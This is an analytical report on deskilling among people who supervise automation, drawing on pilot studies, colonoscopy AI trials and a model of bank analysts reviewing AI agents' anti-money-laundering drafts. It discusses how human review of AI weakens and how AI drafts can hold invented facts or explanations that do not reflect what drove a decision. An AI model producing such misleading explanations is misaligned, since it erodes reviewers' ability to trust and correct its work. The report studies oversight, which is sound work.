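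Airlines add regular training and checks in simulators. The European pilots had four simulator sessions a year, and a quarter of the long-haul captains still went outside the licence limits. The captains' last two sessions had concentrated on command decisions, whereas the first officers had practised hand-flying, so the result doesn't show that simulator practice fails to maintain skill. It may show that pilots keep up the skills their sessions cover. Ebbatson's pilots had all just passed a licence check when he tested them. Examiners rated 22 per cent of them as tolerable but notably weak on his more demanding exercise. Passing the check showed that they met the minimum standard but gave little indication of how they would handle a harder problem.

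In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to encourage hand-flying when conditions were suitable, and its European counterpart issued similar advice. The FAA also made a rule that year requiring practice in recovering from a full stall and flying with unreliable airspeed, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. In 2022 it published longer guidance on managing the flight path, including hand-flying and monitoring the automation.

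It isn't clear how well any of this has worked. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA didn't know how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no adequate way of checking their monitoring and manual skills. The studies of pilots described here mostly date from before the new requirements, and no one seems to have published a test of the same skills before and after them. Accident rates can't resolve this, because aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control have also changed.

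Research on AI still relies on the older evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls aviation the best-established template for deskilling and cites Casner's study as support. Mengelkoch's earlier experiment supports the same pattern, but Casner's 16 volunteers are a small basis for predictions about other professions.

### Pilots and analysts

Almost all of an investigator's work is the kind that the 747 pilots found difficult. The most reassuring result, that the pilots kept their manual flying skills, has no real equivalent in a bank. An investigator who notices that the tile importer pays no rent is more like a pilot who notices that the aircraft should have turned by now. Both have to know what should be happening and compare it with what is happening.

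The pilots had also learned to fly and navigate without the automation before they began to supervise it. All 16 said they had practised hand-flying and beacon navigation extensively in their initial training. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on hand-flying may not hold if airlines cut back that training. A senior investigator who worked cases for ten years before the agent arrived is in roughly the pilots' position, so the studies are a reasonable guide to what she may forget. A junior analyst who starts by approving drafts is like the later operators Bainbridge described. None of these studies tested anyone like this, so they provide almost no direct evidence on never-skilling.

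Pilots also find out about many of their mistakes, whereas an analyst rarely learns that she has wrongly closed an alert. In the simulator, an altitude alert sounded or the controls shook, and an instructor can stop a training session to explain what happened. Bainbridge thought that simulators could not reproduce faults nobody had imagined, but that they could teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. The pilots had better clues too, because a broken altimeter gives a different reading from the others on the panel, while a draft that describes shell companies as trade customers may not conflict with anything else on the analyst's screen.

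In other ways the analyst has the easier job. A pilot who takes over has to keep the aircraft flying while working out what went wrong. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before taking control, which a pilot can't do in an emergency. An analyst who doubts a draft can spend an hour checking the records, if her workload allows it. Each draft also concerns a different customer, which may hold her attention better than a steady instrument reading does. And an agent that makes mistakes fairly often would give her more practice at catching them than an autopilot gives a pilot, provided somebody tells her when she has missed one.

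## Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have measured how specialists perform on real patients without AI, before and after working with it. Much of this research concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing it. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and removes most of those they find. Computer-aided detection is AI software that analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

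The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25 per cent.

Four recent endoscopy studies measured what doctors find without AI after they have worked or trained with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues,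 2025) tracked doctors at a Japanese centre for three years as they worked both with and without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared newly trained doctors who had learned with AI to those who had learned without it.

| Study | Doctors | Unaided examinations | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | 795 before AI arrived, 648 after | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
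| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 678 before AI, 476 after its removal | 31.9% before, 36.3% after, no significant change |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 1,075 before AI, 1,045 after its removal | 28.3% before, 27.2% after, no significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no beginners | 2,356 over three years | No decline, and some improvement |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6, newly trained | 3,000 by doctors trained with AI, 3,000 by the others | 35.5% if trained with AI, 30.3% if not |

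The Norwegian percentages count polyps of at least 5 millimetres rather than adenomas, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

### The fall in Poland

The Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations in the three months before the change with those in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

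Doctors in the study found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before they got the AI software and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. A larger problem is that all the doctors got the software at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered detection.

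The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59 after AI was introduced, which would lower detection because adenomas become more common with age. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which would raise detection. After adjusting for sex and whether patients were over 60, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced. This adjustment is rather crude, since it treats a patient of 61 like one of 85. The records also lacked a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

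Workload also rose. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies went from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The second figure would be higher if it included the first 100 examinations at each centre. Tired or hurried doctors may find less. Margondai and colleagues report a related criticism, that the Polish team gave no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing.

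Critics also say that a real loss of skill should have appeared in the secondary outcomes, none of which fell significantly. However, one of these outcomes, the average number of adenomas per examination, fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This is a drop of about a fifth, roughly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The drop in the average was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), but this does not show that nothing changed.

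The critics have a better argument in the figures for advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer. The doctors found about 0.06 of these per examination in both periods, and slightly more cancers in the second, so they may have been missing only small growths. But advanced adenomas are so uncommon that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half in their detection rate.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months. The doctors also stayed in practice, performing 648 of their 1,382 later examinations without the software. A change of habit seems more likely. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal, cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the bowel lining when AI was on. They think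 such doctors wait for the software to draw a box instead of searching. A doctor who kept up that habit on days without AI would miss more adenomas, even if they could still recognise one.

In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let staff lose their remaining ability to work without AI, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. In their published reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

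The reply also raises the possibility that the earlier trials showing AI to be useful overstated its benefit. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials estimated that AI increased detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in such trials use AI with some patients and become less vigilant with the rest, detection in the unaided group will be lower than it should be, which inflates the measured gain.

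Commentators disagree about which doctors declined most. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the Japanese study, says the less experienced doctors did, although nobody in this group seems to fit that description. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* says the doctors who were best at detection declined most. Chance could explain some of their decline, because doctors who have an unusually good three months tend to do less well in the next three.

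### After the software was removed

Pedersen and colleagues ran their trial at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. The 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and each doctor aimed to do at least 100 before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after its removal. Seven were inexperienced, meaning they had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began.

With AI, the inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent. The researchers expected the gain to last, but after the software was removed, the odds of finding a polyp were only 1.03 times what they had been at the start, after allowing for differences between doctors. Without that adjustment, the rate was 36.3 per cent, which would suggest that the doctors had kept more than half of the gain.

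The counts for individual doctors explain the discrepancy. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and as a group they had found fewer polyps than their colleagues from the beginning. When they nearly dropped out, the average went up. Adding up the counts separately gives a different picture:

| Inexperienced doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
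| The four who did at least 82 examinations in the last phase | 142 of 379 (37.5%) | 178 of 400 (44.5%) | 163 of 420 (38.8%) |
| The three who did 25 or fewer | 74 of 299 (24.7%) | 79 of 251 (31.5%) | 10 of 56 (17.9%) |

The four doctors who carried on returned almost exactly to where they had started. The other three seem to have ended up worse, but with only 56 examinations, their true detection rate could be from about 10 to 30 per cent. People running a training programme would most want to know about these three, because they were the weakest at detection to begin with.

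"No significant change" therefore does not rule out a real change in either direction. The confidence interval for that odds ratio of 1.03 runs from 0.79 to 1.34. For a group starting at 31.9 per cent, this would allow a fall to about 27 per cent or a rise to about 39 per cent, with the rise nearly matching the doctors' gain while the AI was on. The experienced doctors started at 28.3 per cent and could have ended anywhere between 23 and 31 per cent. A decline as large as the one in the Polish study looks unlikely for them, but a smaller decline would fit both studies.

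The comparison may also overstate the doctors' performance in the last phase, because the odds ratio isn't adjusted for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors' later patients had a median age of 61, up from 56, and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease (15 per cent, down from 26). Doctors in this study found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease, so they could be expected to find more in the last phase even if their skill hadn't changed.

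It is harder still to tell whether AI held back the inexperienced doctors' learning. On average, their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and one might expect a doctor with a few hundred colonoscopies behind her to improve in that time anyway. If so, ending up where she started would be a loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite one study in which trainees' detection stopped improving after an initial 300 procedures and another in which it rose after 140, so it isn't clear how much improvement to expect. The trial had no group of trainees who never used AI, which would have settled the question.

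The Norwegian researchers, one of whom (Yuichi Mori) also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A bank would keep its drafting agent running, so its analysts are more like the Polish doctors in this respect. The Norwegian doctors also used AI only briefly. The inexperienced ones used it for about 93 colonoscopies each, and an analyst who approves 20 drafts a day gets through that many in a week.

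### Three years in Japan

Okumura and colleagues followed their doctors for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the centre's examination rooms had detection software. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and used a running total of successes and failures to see whether detection improved or worsened. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

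Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before the software arrived continued to improve in unaided examinations, while the rate for those who had started below 25 per cent did not change. This is reassuring for qualified people who regularly switch between working with and without AI. But all the doctors had access to AI, so gains from three more years of ordinary experience could have hidden a modest loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the results but notes that the study excluded beginners and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the software.

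A dispute about the same data concerns attention rather than lasting skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) points out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and suggests that the boxes draw attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) answers that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so a box would seldom have made a difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching had missed. Both explanations are possible with numbers this small. If Henry and East are right, an agent that lists minor oddities in a customer's payments could distract an analyst from the missing rent.

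### Doctors who trained with AI

Orzeszko and colleagues came closest to testing never-skilling directly. They looked back at six doctors at one Polish centre, each of whom had performed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training. Three had trained with detection software and three without. They compared each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all unaided.

The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, and those who had trained without it in 30.3 per cent. The gap was similar for serrated lesions, flatter growths that are easy to overlook (12.5 per cent against 7.1). The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although 38 per cent of those times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's frequent false alarms may have helped, because having to check each alert gets trainees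 into the habit of looking closely.

Six doctors trained with AI, and each examined 1,000 of the 6,000 patients. The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, looks well clear of zero, but the researchers describe no adjustment for patients sharing a doctor. Examining more patients would measure these six doctors' detection rates more precisely, but would provide little evidence about how training with AI affects other doctors.

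Trainees' detection rates vary widely even without AI, from 14 to 36 per cent in one study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had beaten the other three, chance alone would produce a split that clean, in one direction or the other, in 2 of the 20 possible groupings, or one time in ten. The trainees were also not assigned at random. They had several different mentors, and the researchers had no figures for their detection during training, so a good teacher or a talented trainee could account for much of the gap.

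The result still deserves some weight because it came from the right comparison and contradicted the common fear. A hospital would learn far more by repeating the comparison with 60 randomly assigned trainees than by running another before-and-after study of consultants.

### What medical educators have measured

Other research on less experienced doctors mostly measures what they do while they can see AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

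Systems in actual use make mistakes far less often than that, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the figures are a poor guide to error rates in a real clinic. The difference between the groups is more useful. The two groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were good, and a hospital that looked only at those cases would have thought them equally competent. The more experienced group did better when the suggestion was wrong. If juniors who work with AI never gain that kind of experience, their employer loses some of its protection against bad advice and may not notice until the AI makes a mistake.

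These experiments didn't test what anyone could do later without AI. In the summer of 2026, Sánchez searched four databases for studies of doctors in any specialty, including trainees. He found only one, the Polish study, with direct evidence of how doctors performed without AI after being exposed to it. He selected the studies by himself and left out the Norwegian, Japanese and Orzeszko studies, so his review can't show that nobody has tested trainees in radiology or pathology this way.

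Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, collect many of educators' concerns. They describe a second-year resident who struggled to explain the reasoning in their flawless AI-generated note. A junior analyst could easily have the same difficulty with an AI-drafted case narrative. They also cite a survey in which 85.5 per cent of graduate medical trainees said they already used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, while 97.1 per cent had received no formal teaching about AI.

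Tsim and colleagues cite experimental evidence from medical students as an example of mis-skilling. Students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and the misled students' confidence stopped matching how often they were right. The worry is reasonable, but a student who is misled about one case may not carry the mistake into the next.

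Their own paper sorts tasks by whether a learner should hand them to AI, share them with it or keep them. It predicts that learners who sort tasks wrongly fail to acquire skills, but doesn't test this. So far, the educators they cite have measured how widely trainees use AI and how bad advice affects them at the time, but the idea that a generation of doctors will fail to learn clinical reasoning is still a prediction.

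### A box on a screen and a finished draft

A doctor who uses detection software during a colonoscopy still performs the whole examination. She steers the camera, looks behind the folds and decides whether each spot the software marks is a growth. She can check a marked spot at a glance, and if she removes a growth, a laboratory can report what it was. Neither she nor an analyst gets a similar report on what they missed.

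A bank's monitoring system is similar in that it raises an alert but the analyst still has to investigate. The nearest medical equivalent of a drafting agent would be a machine that performed the colonoscopy alone and gave the doctor a report to sign.

This difference makes the encouraging result from Orzeszko and colleagues less relevant to financial crime analysts. If their trainees learned from false alarms, they did so because each alarm made them look harder at the bowel. The draft on the tile importer doesn't prompt an analyst to look harder. An agent that marked six matching addresses and left her to explain them would be more like the detection software, and she might learn something from it.

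The Polish decline, if AI caused it, was probably a lapse in visual searching. An investigator depends more on knowing what a tile business ought to be paying for, and she wouldn't necessarily forget that because she had stopped scanning statements closely. The effect in banks may still be larger, since an agent does the whole investigation while the doctors' AI only displayed a box, but inferring this from the Polish result assumes that investigators would lose the same skill. Studies of doctors with 27 years' experience are also little help in predicting the effect on junior analysts who have yet to learn what a business should be paying for.

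Experiments on diagnosis from written cases resemble an analyst's work more closely, though they too measured performance with the AI on. In one that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is now old, but the gap between its score and that of the doctors who used it is still interesting. Sánchez hypothesises that a doctor can check a box with little effort, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis also fits the importer's draft.

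Omissions are particularly hard to catch. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers examined breast scans with and without AI. When the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when they read the same cases unaided. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with errors. But these readers missed more cancers even with the whole image in front of them, and an analyst reading a draft may not have the relevant record open.

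One could reply that unaided skill doesn't matter if the AI is always available and people do better with it. Breast screening provides good evidence for this view. In a Swedish trial of over 105,000 women, also reviewed by Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers found between screenings were no more common. The evidence for colonoscopy is less complete. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that detection software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. UCSF CODEX reports that the American Gastroenterological Association drafted a recommendation in favour of the software but, after heavy public comment, decided to make no recommendation.

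Hospitals can eventually find out whether doctors and AI together catch more cancers than doctors alone, because a cancer that both missed is usually discovered later. Banks seldom learn which launderers they missed, so they would find it much harder to show that an analyst working with an AI agent catches more launderers than she did alone.

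## How the human check could weaken over several years

The harm a weak reviewer does depends on how often the drafts are wrong. In December 2026, Bretton AI, a company that sells AI agents to banks, released L1 AML Bench, a test of first-level alert investigation. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports how 14 leading models did on the test's 79 cases. A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate and produced an accurate record that a bank could defend. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 34 per cent.

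An agent can fail a case even when its decision is right. Across all the models, 65 per cent of decisions matched those of human analysts, but only 28 per cent of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. So about 37 per cent of attempts reached the same decision as the analysts but with inadequate reasoning or documentation. For example, an agent that closes an alert on an innocent student for a bad reason fails the test, even though it hasn't missed any money laundering. The analysts could also have been wrong in some cases.

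Most of the wrong decisions were errors of judgment, which accounted for at least 70 per cent of them in 11 of the 14 models. The rest were errors in the data. The models often identified the warning signs but still reached the wrong conclusion. They did worst on cases with ten or more counterparties, where the average pass rate was 13 per cent. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. A missed escalation is the more dangerous mistake for a bank to approve, because few people look again at a closed alert.

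*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists other faults in unconstrained AI drafts: invented facts, weak sourcing, and explanations that don't reflect what drove the decision. Misleading explanations are especially hard to spot by reading. A draft might recommend closing an alert because the customer is a registered company, when the model would have recommended closing it even if the customer were not. The paper proposes changing a detail of the case and checking whether the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly. A reviewer who has only the finished draft can't run this test.

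Bretton benefits if these models look unreliable alone, because it sells agents that add controls to models like them. According to The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents*, Bretton's product combines a language model with fixed rules and requires a person to review each case before the final decision. A bank's agent may therefore do better than the models in the test. The 79 cases also probably included a far higher share that deserved escalation than a real queue does. Where nine alerts in ten are false, a model could make the right decision 90 per cent of the time by closing every alert. The benchmark shows what kinds of error a reviewer has to catch, but a bank can't use it to work out how many of its own agent's drafts are wrong.

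### A model of the catch rate

Banks haven't published catch rates over time, but a simple model shows how practice, learning and forgetting could combine. All the parameters below are invented, so the results illustrate a mechanism and don't predict what will happen at any bank.

Let s be a reviewer's catch rate. In a year it changes by

g·q·(S − s) − d·(1 − q)·s, where q = p + r·(1 − p)

The symbols have these meanings:

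- S is the catch rate of a fully practised investigator.
- g is how quickly practice closes the gap between s and S.
- d is how quickly skill fades without practice.
- p is the practice share, the share of investigative working time spent on cases without an agent's draft.
- r is how much an hour of review teaches relative to an hour of unaided work, so r = 0 means that review teaches nothing.
- q is the total effective practice from both kinds of work.

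Practice speeds up the reviewer's learning and slows her forgetting. As her skill grows, she has less left to learn and more to forget, so learning slows and forgetting speeds up. Her catch rate settles where the two balance, at S·g·q ÷ (g·q + d·(1 − q)).

Suppose S = 0.8, g = 0.6, d = 0.2 and r = 0. Even a fully practised investigator then misses one wrong draft in five. The table shows the long-run catch rate, and the catch rates after three years of a novice who starts at 0.1 and an expert who starts at 0.8.

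| Practice share | Settled catch rate | Novice after three years | Expert after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

A practice share of 0.1 is plausible, since McKinsey advises banks to keep manual work below 15 to 20 per cent of the total. At a share of 0.1, the expert loses more than a third of her catch rate in three years, and the novice hardly improves.

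Forgetting explains the expert's decline but very little of the novice's failure to improve. If d were zero, the expert would stay at 0.8, but the novice would still reach only 0.22 after three years at the same practice share. Studies of experienced pilots and doctors mostly provide evidence about d, but p and r matter much more for juniors.

The results are also sensitive to r. If an hour of review teaches a fifth as much as an hour of unaided work (r = 0.2), the settled catch rate at p = 0.1 rises from 0.20 to 0.43. The effect is large because the analyst spends nine-tenths of her time reviewing. At r = 0.44, her catch rate would settle at about 0.6, as if she spent half her time on unaided cases and learned nothing from the drafts.

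No study has measured r for investigators. Shen and Tamkin's results for programmers who pasted in finished code suggest a low value. But the finding that people learned more from reading one good cover letter than from practising alone suggests a value above 1, at least for writing. If drafts teach an analyst bad habits, r could be negative.

The evidence on d is just as unsettled. If forgetting caused the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres, d would have to be about 2 or more, ten times the value assumed here. The Norwegian and Japanese results, however, are compatible with a value near zero. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and others, which found that unused skills fade faster in thinking tasks than in physical ones. The pilots' simulator results fit that pattern.

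The model also leaves out automation bias, because it treats the catch rate as a matter of skill. It doesn't count false alarms either, so a reviewer who was useless to the bank because they rejected every draft would still have a perfect catch rate.

### When success leads to more delegation

The model above keeps the practice share fixed, but a bank may give its agent more work as results come in. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) examine this case in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. When they hold delegation fixed, skill settles at a single level, and their formula for it matches the one above with r = 0 and S = 1.

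In this version of the model, people rely on AI more whenever it appears to do better than they do alone. In the long run, they end up either with high skill and no delegation or with no skill and complete delegation. A small difference in starting skill or early reliance can decide which outcome a person reaches, and beginners are the most vulnerable. When the AI is more capable, or when people overestimate what it can do, a wider range of starting points leads to the low-skill outcome. In a variant where people also learn by studying the AI's output, that outcome becomes less severe but doesn't disappear.

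Bank managers make most of these choices, and they can easily overestimate the agent's accuracy because missed errors rarely come to light. If the agent appears to make no mistakes, managers will give it more alerts. Analysts will then get less practice, which will make the agent's mistakes even harder for them to notice.

Other models produce similar results. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people also delegate more when those around them do, and complete dependence is a stable outcome however capable the AI is. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a model in which people learn much less from tasks they do with AI, and suggests that the loss may stay hidden while tasks remain familiar. The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume that skill grows with practice and fades when AI does the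 work.

### The race with better agents

Agents are improving, so reviewers may have fewer errors to catch. The number of errors that get through is the number of drafts, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong drafts that reviewers miss. For 10,000 drafts:

| Drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1,000) | 0.8 | 800 | 200 |
| 5% (500) | 0.2 | 100 | 400 |
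| 2.5% (250) | 0.2 | 50 | 200 |

If the share of the agent's errors that reviewers catch falls from 80 to 20 per cent, the bank will miss twice as many errors even if the agent makes half as many. The agent would have to make three-quarters fewer errors to keep the number missed the same. If reviewers learn something from the drafts and their catch rate settles at 43 per cent instead, a cut of about 65 per cent, to an error rate of about 3.5 per cent, would be enough.

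The bank would probably see the benefit before the harm. Suppose it replaces an agent that gets 10 per cent of drafts wrong with one that gets 5 per cent wrong, and its expert reviewers' practice share drops to 0.1 on the same day. At first the reviewers still catch 80 per cent of errors, so missed errors fall from 200 to 100 per 10,000 drafts. As their skill fades, missed errors rise back to 200 after about 20 months and reach roughly 250 after three years. If the bank could count missed errors at the end of the first year, it would find about 160 and consider the new agent a success, because that is still below the original 200.

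Huang and Vishnoi prove a similar result for people who start out less skilled than the AI. In their model, any early advantage from using AI eventually ends, and these people then perform worse than they would have without it. However, Huang and Vishnoi assume that people who practise alone keep improving towards perfection, and so eventually overtake any imperfect AI. That is probably not true of most investigators, and the result may not hold if people stop improving before they reach the agent's level.

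The table may also overstate the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. As agents improve, the mistakes that are easiest to spot will probably disappear first, so the catch rate could fall even if reviewers stay as skilled as they are now.

### Why the numbers on a dashboard can mislead

Banks can easily measure the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change an agent's recommendation. Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* advises them to treat a steady fall in this rate, together with sparse or formulaic notes, as a possible sign of automation bias. Its example is an invented lending team whose override rate drops sharply over eighteen months while the model's accuracy stays the same.

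A fall in overrides can also be good news. Suppose reviewers override only wrong drafts, and the override rate falls from 8 to 4 per cent. The agent's error rate may have dropped from 10 to 5 per cent while reviewers still catch 80 per cent of the errors, which would halve the number of missed errors from 200 to 100 per 10,000 drafts. Or the agent may still get 10 per cent of drafts wrong while reviewers now catch only 40 per cent of the errors, which would raise the number missed from 200 to 600.

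Deloitte's example states that accuracy held steady, but a bank may not know whether its own agent's accuracy has. If the bank measures accuracy by how often reviewers accept the agent's drafts, the figure will rise when reviewers stop checking them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs is not reviewing it. The comparison is useful for finding such extreme cases, provided somebody other than the reviewers has measured the errors. But matching rates are little evidence of good review, because an analyst could match the error rate by overriding drafts at random. If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and she overrides 10 per cent at random, she catches only one error in ten and overrides 900 good drafts in every 10,000 she reviews.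 *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and says that organisations should also review individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the decisions where the person agreed with the machine, because that is where missed errors would be.

Asking reviewers how sure they are would probably not help either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a good deal. An activity log would have shown a lot of checking. Similarly, an analyst could open every source record linked to the tile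 importer's draft and still not find the evidence that would expose an error in it.

### How experienced staff hide the change

A team's results can hold up for years because some of its investigators learned the job before the agent arrived. They answer juniors' questions and correct weak cases, so nobody finds out how the juniors would manage alone. They may also get more of the practice, because the cases people can still learn from go to the most experienced investigators. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) expects agents to take over most routine work and people to step in mainly for complex cases and system failures. Bretton AI (2026) describes a similar division in its marketing, where agents handle first-level reviews and the most complex investigations depend on an experienced investigator's judgment.

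With the parameters used earlier and r = 0, a team of eight experts and two novices who each review the same number of drafts starts with an average catch rate of 0.66. If the experts spend half their time on unaided work and the novices a tenth, the average falls to 0.56 after three years, which a bank might attribute to a bad year. If five of the experts then leave and novices replace them, it drops to 0.28. The two original novices would be at 0.15, when they could have reached 0.68 on unaided work, but the departures would look like the cause of the drop.

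Deloitte describes a similar hypothetical case about money laundering. A bank brings in an agent to triage alerts and cuts the number of experienced investigators. Eighteen months later, the agent flags a complicated cross-border case with low confidence, and the mostly junior team closes it. A later review finds that the bank should have filed a SAR. The story is plausible, but Deloitte sells advice on such problems and offers no real example. The closest documented case is that of the accounting firm AccComp.

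### Whether a good enough agent makes the decline harmless

An agent that got only 2 per cent of drafts wrong would leave 200 errors in 10,000 drafts if nobody reviewed them. That is no more than skilled reviewers leave when the agent gets 10 per cent wrong. With a still better agent, the bank would miss fewer errors with no human check than it once did with a good one. Keeping people in practice also costs money, and customers gain nothing if a bank gives their cases to an analyst who makes more mistakes than the agent.

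A simulation by Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, gives some support to this view. It models organisations whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. In a bank, this could be the agent that validates drafts. While the checker works, an organisation with the weakest checker detects 86.8 per cent of errors and one with the strongest detects 99.3 per cent. But the organisation with the strongest checker also finds routine practice for its staff no longer worth paying for. When its checker first fails, its staff detect only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent at the organisation with the weakest checker. Averaged over good and bad periods, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors (8.8 per cent against 15 per cent).

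The managers in this simulation foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors, but they choose to let the skill go because the strong checker makes it less valuable. A real bank bears only part of the harm from laundering, much of which falls on victims of the underlying crimes. In another run, with a checker of medium quality, an organisation that bore 30 per cent of the harm kept less than a quarter of the skill it would have kept if it had borne all the harm. So even if some loss of skill is sensible, banks have an incentive to allow too much.

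The averages also don't show when the errors occur. During interruptions, the organisation with the strong checker misses 41.3 per cent of errors, against 23 per cent for the one with the weak checker. A bank can plan for an ordinary outage by letting alerts wait for a day or two. It is harder to plan for a launderer who switches to a method the agent doesn't recognise, because the agent will keep producing fluent drafts and the analysts would face unfamiliar cases without being warned that it was failing. The agent's error rate on last year's cases is of little use in estimating this risk.

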